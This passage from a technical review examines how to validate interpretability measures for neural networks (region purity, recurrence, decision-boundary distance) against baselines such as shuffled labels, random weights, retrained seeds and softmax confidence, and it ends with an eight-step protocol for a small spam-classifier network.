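On Spambase with three layers, 46% of the test regions are new. Of the roughly 920 test emails, at least 235 fall in new regions. The upper limit is 648, because each of the 272 familiar regions contains at least one test email. The training data therefore provide no purity value for between about a quarter and 70% of the test emails.

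Barua and colleagues interpret recurrence as a sign of how well the network generalises, but recurrence also depends on how finely the network divides the data. A network with one linear region has perfect recurrence even if it classifies badly, and a network that classifies well will still have poor recurrence if it has very many regions.

A rule that statisticians use to estimate the number of undiscovered species gives a suitable baseline. If the regions were fixed without looking at the training samples, the share of new samples that land in unoccupied regions would roughly equal the share of training samples that are alone in their region. For example, if 20 of 100 training samples are alone, about 20% of new samples should land in unoccupied regions. If 45% do, training has probably shaped the regions around individual training samples. The body of the Re3 paper doesn't give how many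 training samples are alone in their region, so readers can't make this comparison.

Recurrence also does not show that the regions match the classes. Barua and colleagues say in their discussion that "class-coherent regions" indicate general patterns rather than memorisation, but the table they cite, which reports recurrence and coverage, contains no information about classes.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

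The shuffled-label baseline tests whether purity is informative by computing it with randomly shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs.

The three-unit network places the 20 samples in regions of ten, six, three and one. Eleven samples belong to class A and nine to class B, and average label purity is 90%. Shuffling the labels gives 65% on average. Only 230 of the 167,960 ways to distribute the eleven A labels give a purity of 90% or more, so a random shuffle reaches that level with probability 0.14%. The regions therefore sort these samples by class, even though there are only four regions and one has a single sample.

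Region purity can be higher than it would be with shuffled labels even in an untrained network, because samples of the same class often lie close together and any division of the input space into compact pieces tends to keep them together. Isolating the effect of training therefore requires repeating the measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture. The difference in purity between the two networks shows what training added.

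Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made randomisation tests of this kind well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a prediction. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, and another trains the network on shuffled labels. If a map looks much the same afterwards, it can't be explaining what the original network learned. Barua and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as a warning about global summaries, but the body of their paper includes neither test.

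Some of the earlier results already provide such a comparison. On MNIST, the purity of linear regions and the activation-boundary distance were about the same before and after training, so neither shows what the network has learned. The similarity of activation patterns within a class, however, depended on training. The degree of similarity between two patterns is therefore more informative about what a network has learned than whether they are identical.

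A different check is to train the network on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise random labels, so purity on the training samples may be high even though there is no rule to learn. Purity on new samples should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the training data into the test data, or the code contains an error.

### Checking against known answers

The most direct way to test a distance method is to run it on a network with a boundary simple enough to work out by hand. In the three-unit network, a correct method returns a decision-boundary distance of 0.35 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (0.4, 0.4). The second point is the harder test because the gradient there is zero. Paiton and colleagues used the same approach to find errors in curvature formulas, applying them to spheres.

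Data generated from a known rule are also useful, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. If the distance a method computes differs from the one the rule implies, the method may be wrong, or the network may not have learned the rule exactly. Setting the network's weights by hand avoids this ambiguity.

Caicedo and colleagues tested NObSP on synthetic data with known component functions. It scored 0.989 for recovering those functions, compared with 0.966 for a version of SHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients, another attribution method. This supports NObSP's estimates of contributions but doesn't validate neighbourhood purity, which also depends on the choice of neighbours and on whether their labels are informative about the input.

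In larger networks, the exact distance is usually infeasible to compute, but it can be bounded from below with a guarantee and from above by search. At (2, 0.1), interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.50, and the line to (1, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.55. With both bounds, we can also tell which inputs can be safely compared. An input whose distance lies between 0.60 and 0.90 is certainly farther from the boundary than (2, 0.1). If its distance instead lies between 0.52 and 1.00, the order is uncertain, even though the upper bounds alone would suggest that it is much farther away.

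### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change something about the data or the model and check whether the measure responds as it should. For example, path purity dropped when Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the coloured patches on their cat and dog images. They already knew that the network relied on the patches, so the drop shows that path purity responds when a cue that drives the predictions stops matching the labels.

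They confirmed the result with a second method. For each test image, they found the 75 training images with the closest activations at each layer and counted how many had a patch of the same colour. For images with red patches, more than 90% of these neighbours also had red patches, even after the colours no longer matched the animals. Images with rarer patch colours, such as green, had few neighbours of the same colour. But the training set contains few green patches, so this would happen even if the network responded strongly to green.

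Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured how well a group predicts the network's output. For the hair-colour network, they trained a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the network's class from an image's path:

| Information about the image | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Cluster in the last layer only (5 clusters) | 71% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the last layer | 81% |
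| Full path, 10 clusters in the last layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the last layer | about 90% |

The paths therefore retain most, but not all, of the information about the network's decision. Going from five to fifteen clusters triples the number of possible paths, so a person has more to inspect. A complete test would also report how often always guessing the network's most common prediction would match its actual predictions. That baseline could be fairly high if the network predicts one hair colour much more often than the others.

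One can also intervene on the model. In the three-unit network, b is on in every region that contains class A. Setting b to zero makes the score −1 everywhere, so the network predicts B for every input, which confirms that predicting class A depends on b. In a network with thousands of units, zeroing a unit associated with a class may not change the predictions, because other units can carry the same information.

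### Retraining with new seeds

Two networks with the same architecture and training data will still differ if they start from different random weights. A finding about one network's regions may therefore result from its particular starting weights. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues examined this problem for decision boundaries in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022).

Activation patterns from two networks can't be compared directly, because the first hidden unit in one has no particular connection to the first hidden unit in the other. But one can compare which samples share a region in each network. Suppose one network groups four samples as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both networks put samples 1 and 2 together, and both keep sample 4 apart from 1 and from 2, so they agree on three of the six pairs.

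This simple count is misleading if nearly every sample has its own region, because almost all pairs are then in different regions in both networks, and agreement is close to 100% for any two networks. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. For distances, it is enough to check whether the same samples are close to the boundary in each network.

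Burfitt and colleagues varied the dropout rate, the share of units in the last hidden layer that training ignores at random in each step. At each setting, they trained ten networks from different random weights and reported the spread of their boundary volumes. They found a rise in volume between classes in convolutional networks, but it was slight and noisy on CIFAR-10.

Burfitt and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with two standard algorithms, SGD and Adam. As dropout increased, the volume between classes fell with SGD and rose with Adam. Anyone who had tried only one algorithm, even with ten random seeds, could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the effect of dropout.

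Burfitt and colleagues trained networks with higher dropout rates for longer, so that each network came close to its best training accuracy. They trained one set of convolutional networks for 200 passes through the data without dropout and 450 at the highest rate. Part of the trend in boundary volume could therefore come from longer training.

They also checked the sampling error, which was small. The estimates settled after about 6,000 random points, well below the 100,000 used. But more points don't help if the search at each one misses a nearby boundary, so the narrow confidence interval may be centred on the wrong value.

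### Predicting errors

If purity and distance describe how a network classifies inputs, they might help to predict its mistakes. The natural baseline is softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to its predicted class. The network already computes this probability, whereas purity requires labelled samples and distance often requires a search for the decision boundary.

Distance doesn't always add information beyond confidence. If all the data from two classes fall in one linear region, the distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the same number for every input. Confidence also rises with the gap, so distance and confidence rank the inputs identically. The rankings can differ only if the slope of the score varies. In the three-unit network, (1, 1) and (2, −1) both have a score of 1 and a confidence of 73%, but their distances are 0.35 and 0.50. Only tests on real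 data can show whether the more distant of two such inputs is less likely to be wrong.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that neighbouring samples can improve on confidence scores. Its trust score measures how closely the classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. To calculate it, Jiang, Kim and colleagues discard outlying training samples, then divide the distance to the nearest sample of any other class by the distance to the nearest sample of the predicted class. If those distances are 3 and 2, the trust score is 1.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer.

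High trust scores identified correct predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did, and low trust scores did the same for incorrect predictions. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier is likely to agree with the best possible classifier when its trust score is high. The trust score is related to neighbourhood purity, since both use the labels of nearby training samples, but it measures distance to samples rather than to the decision boundary.

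*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a model that combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class with the classifier's output probabilities to estimate whether the prediction is right. This suggests that a better test of purity is whether it adds information to the classifier's confidence, since a measure can be useful without beating confidence.

Suppose a network makes 200 predictions with about 90% confidence, 100 with high neighbourhood purity and 100 with low. If four of the high-purity predictions and sixteen of the low-purity ones are wrong, purity adds a lot of information beyond confidence. If ten are wrong in each group, it adds none at this confidence level, even if purity and accuracy are strongly correlated over the whole dataset. Purity can also fail on the same predictions as confidence, as it did when NObSP found only space heaters near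 the misclassified picket fence.

### A measure that needs the answer

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, report strong correlations between a related measure and a network's errors. They describe each image by how much each channel in a convolutional layer contributes to the score of the image's true class. They then compare this list of contributions with the average list for training images of the same class:

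- decision pattern shift = 1 − the cosine similarity between the two lists

For example, suppose the average contributions of two channels are 3 and 1, and a test image has contributions of 1 and 3. The cosine similarity is 6/10, so the shift is 0.4.

Deng and colleagues compared each image's shift with its loss minus the average training loss of its class. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The correlation was at least 0.78 across the datasets and architectures they tested. They found similar links for whole classes and datasets.

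However, the measure can't be used to predict errors in advance, because it requires the image's true class. If the true class is known, the probability that the network gives it is a much simpler baseline and predicts the loss perfectly, since the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. For new images, the measure would have to use the predicted class instead, and a misclassified image might look quite typical of the wrong class.

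The theory behind the correlation is also incomplete. Deng and colleagues derive a link between the loss and the sum of the contributions, but the shift measures only their proportions. In the example, the test image's contributions of 1 and 3 add up to 4, as the average's do, so the true class's score is unchanged even though the shift is 0.4. Contributions of 0.3 and 0.1 would have a shift of zero, but the score would be a tenth as high. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities are not identical and rely on the experiments to show that they usually change together.

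Contributions also separate the classes better than raw activations do. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using contributions in place of activations raised average similarity within classes from 0.894 to 0.973 and lowered similarity to the closest other class from 0.542 to 0.109. The fall between classes could partly be an artefact. Raw activations after a ReLU are never negative, so even those of different classes tend to be similar. Multiplying each class's activations by its own random list of plus and minus signs would leave similarities within the class unchanged but move those between classes towards zero, although the signs contain no information about the images. Random signs can't produce the rise within classes, so that rise is better evidence.

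Label errors weaken the measure. When Deng and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the correlation for one network fell from 0.930 to 0.855. Purity has the same weakness because it also depends on correct labels.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared cluster paths with softmax confidence on a different task, detecting images unlike the kind the network was trained on. They flag an image if few training images share its path, so they measure the group's coverage rather than its purity. For this task they formed the clusters from six summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as the mean and the maximum.

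The table shows averages over seven sets of unfamiliar images. A higher AUC means the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. The last two columns show the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Familiar images | AUC, softmax | AUC, paths | Missed, softmax | Missed, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.85 | 0.97 | 55% | 7% |
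| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 21% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 72% | 7% |

The advantage is large for faces and CIFAR-10, though part of it may come from tuning. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using images from a large random collection that also supplied one of the seven test sets. They argue that this is fair because the collection doesn't overlap with the familiar images, but they still tuned the method on one kind of unfamiliar image used in the tests.

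The results don't show that rare paths predict ordinary mistakes. A photograph of a house number is easy to tell from a celebrity's face, but a photograph of a blond woman that the network classifies as brown-haired may follow one of the network's most common paths.

### Predicting generalisation

Distances to the decision boundary can also be used to predict how well a whole network will do on new data. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2019), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues estimated these distances in several layers of many trained networks. They used the distribution of the distances to predict each network's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its performance on training data and on test data.

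Distances in the input space are less reliable predictors of generalisation, because the shortest route to the boundary often runs in directions along which real data hardly vary. In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (2023), Mouton, Theunissen and Davel restricted the search to the directions along which the data vary most. They found that ordinary input distances don't generally predict generalisation, but that the restricted ones can. This supports taking the spread of the data into account, for example by dividing distance by it.

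Boundary volume offers a smaller test of the same idea. If it tracks generalisation, one could choose a dropout rate without labelled test data by looking for the lowest volume near the training images. For the convolutional networks that Burfitt and colleagues trained with Adam, this would have worked fairly well:

| Dataset | Dropout with the lowest boundary volume | Dropout with the best test accuracy |
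|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 to 0.3 | levels off from 0.3 to 0.5 |

But measuring accuracy on held-out labelled data is simpler and answers the question directly. Boundary volume would be worth measuring mainly if labelled data were scarce, and the relationship would first have to hold for more than a few architectures.

For predictions about whole networks, average softmax confidence on unlabelled test data is again a baseline that takes little compute. If a network's average confidence is 95% on its training images but 80% on new ones, its accuracy has probably dropped too. Decision-boundary distances would have to give better estimates than this to be useful here.

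### Tests with people

The claim that isolated examples miss patterns is partly about people, so it should be tested in experiments with people. The 2016 LIME paper includes a useful example of such an experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 students. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

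The studies of regions and paths mostly rely on the researchers' own judgement. Kroeger and Bindschaedler looked at the images on several paths themselves and described what the images had in common. They use the number of possible paths as a proxy for the mental effort required, but this count doesn't directly measure anyone's effort. For a vision transformer, a large image network, they asked a language model to name the clusters. Names such as "warm red-orange tones" are plausible, but that doesn't show that a person could use them to find a fault.

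Inspecting the groups in that network would also take a user a lot of work, because the images followed 28,712 different paths. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47%.

A fair experiment would plant a shortcut in a network and divide participants into three groups, with the same amount of time for each. One group would see twenty well-chosen LIME explanations, another would see the purity, coverage and distances of the largest regions, and the last would see both. The experimenters would record who finds the shortcut and how well each person predicts the network's output on new inputs. Asking participants whether the display helped isn't enough, because people can feel they understand a model without being able to predict its output.

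### A protocol for one small network

The single-layer spam network in the Re3 study is a suitable size for a complete validation. It has eight hidden units, and its roughly 3,680 training emails occupy 195 regions, an average of about 19 per region. About 920 more emails are available for testing.

1. Fix the rules in advance. Decide on the smallest region whose purity you will interpret, such as 20 emails, and on how much improvement over softmax confidence would count as useful. Standardise the features using the training data only.
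2. Check the arithmetic. Compare A x + D with the network's score for every test email, not just the overall accuracy. Then move each email 99% and 101% of its activation-boundary distance towards the nearest activation boundary. The activation pattern should stay the same after the shorter move and change after the longer one.
3. Measure purity on new data. Give each test email the most common training label in its region, and count how often this is right. For emails in the six test regions without training emails, use the most common label overall. Also report what share of the emails falls in regions above the minimum size.
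4. Compare purity with chance. Shuffle the training labels 1,000 times and recompute average purity each time. Then repeat step 3 with untrained networks of the same size, to see how much of the result comes from training.
5. Compute exact decision-boundary distances. Eight units allow at most 256 activation patterns. For each email, find the closest decision-boundary point in each region that exists and keep the smallest distance. This takes at most about 236,000 small optimisation problems, which a standard solver can handle.
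6. Retrain the network ten times with new random weights. Compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, and check whether the same emails are close to the decision boundary each time. Report the range of every result, not just the average.
7. Test an explanation by intervening. Suppose the formula of a large spam region gives one word a high weight. Set that word's frequency to zero in all the region's emails, run the network again and count the changed predictions. Do the same with a word whose weight is near zero. The formula already guarantees the result for emails that stay in the region, so pay most attention to those that leave it.
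8. Predict the errors. Fit one model that predicts whether the network is wrong from softmax confidence alone, and another that also uses neighbourhood purity and decision-boundary distance. Use cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the models to part of the test emails and evaluates them on the rest.

The last step needs the most data. If the network gets 10% of the test emails wrong, there are only about 92 errors to predict. With that few errors, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. If adding purity and distance raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81, the improvement could easily be due to chance, and finding out would require more emails. A rise to 0.90 that appears in all ten retrained networks would be good evidence that the two measures contain information about errors that confidence does not.
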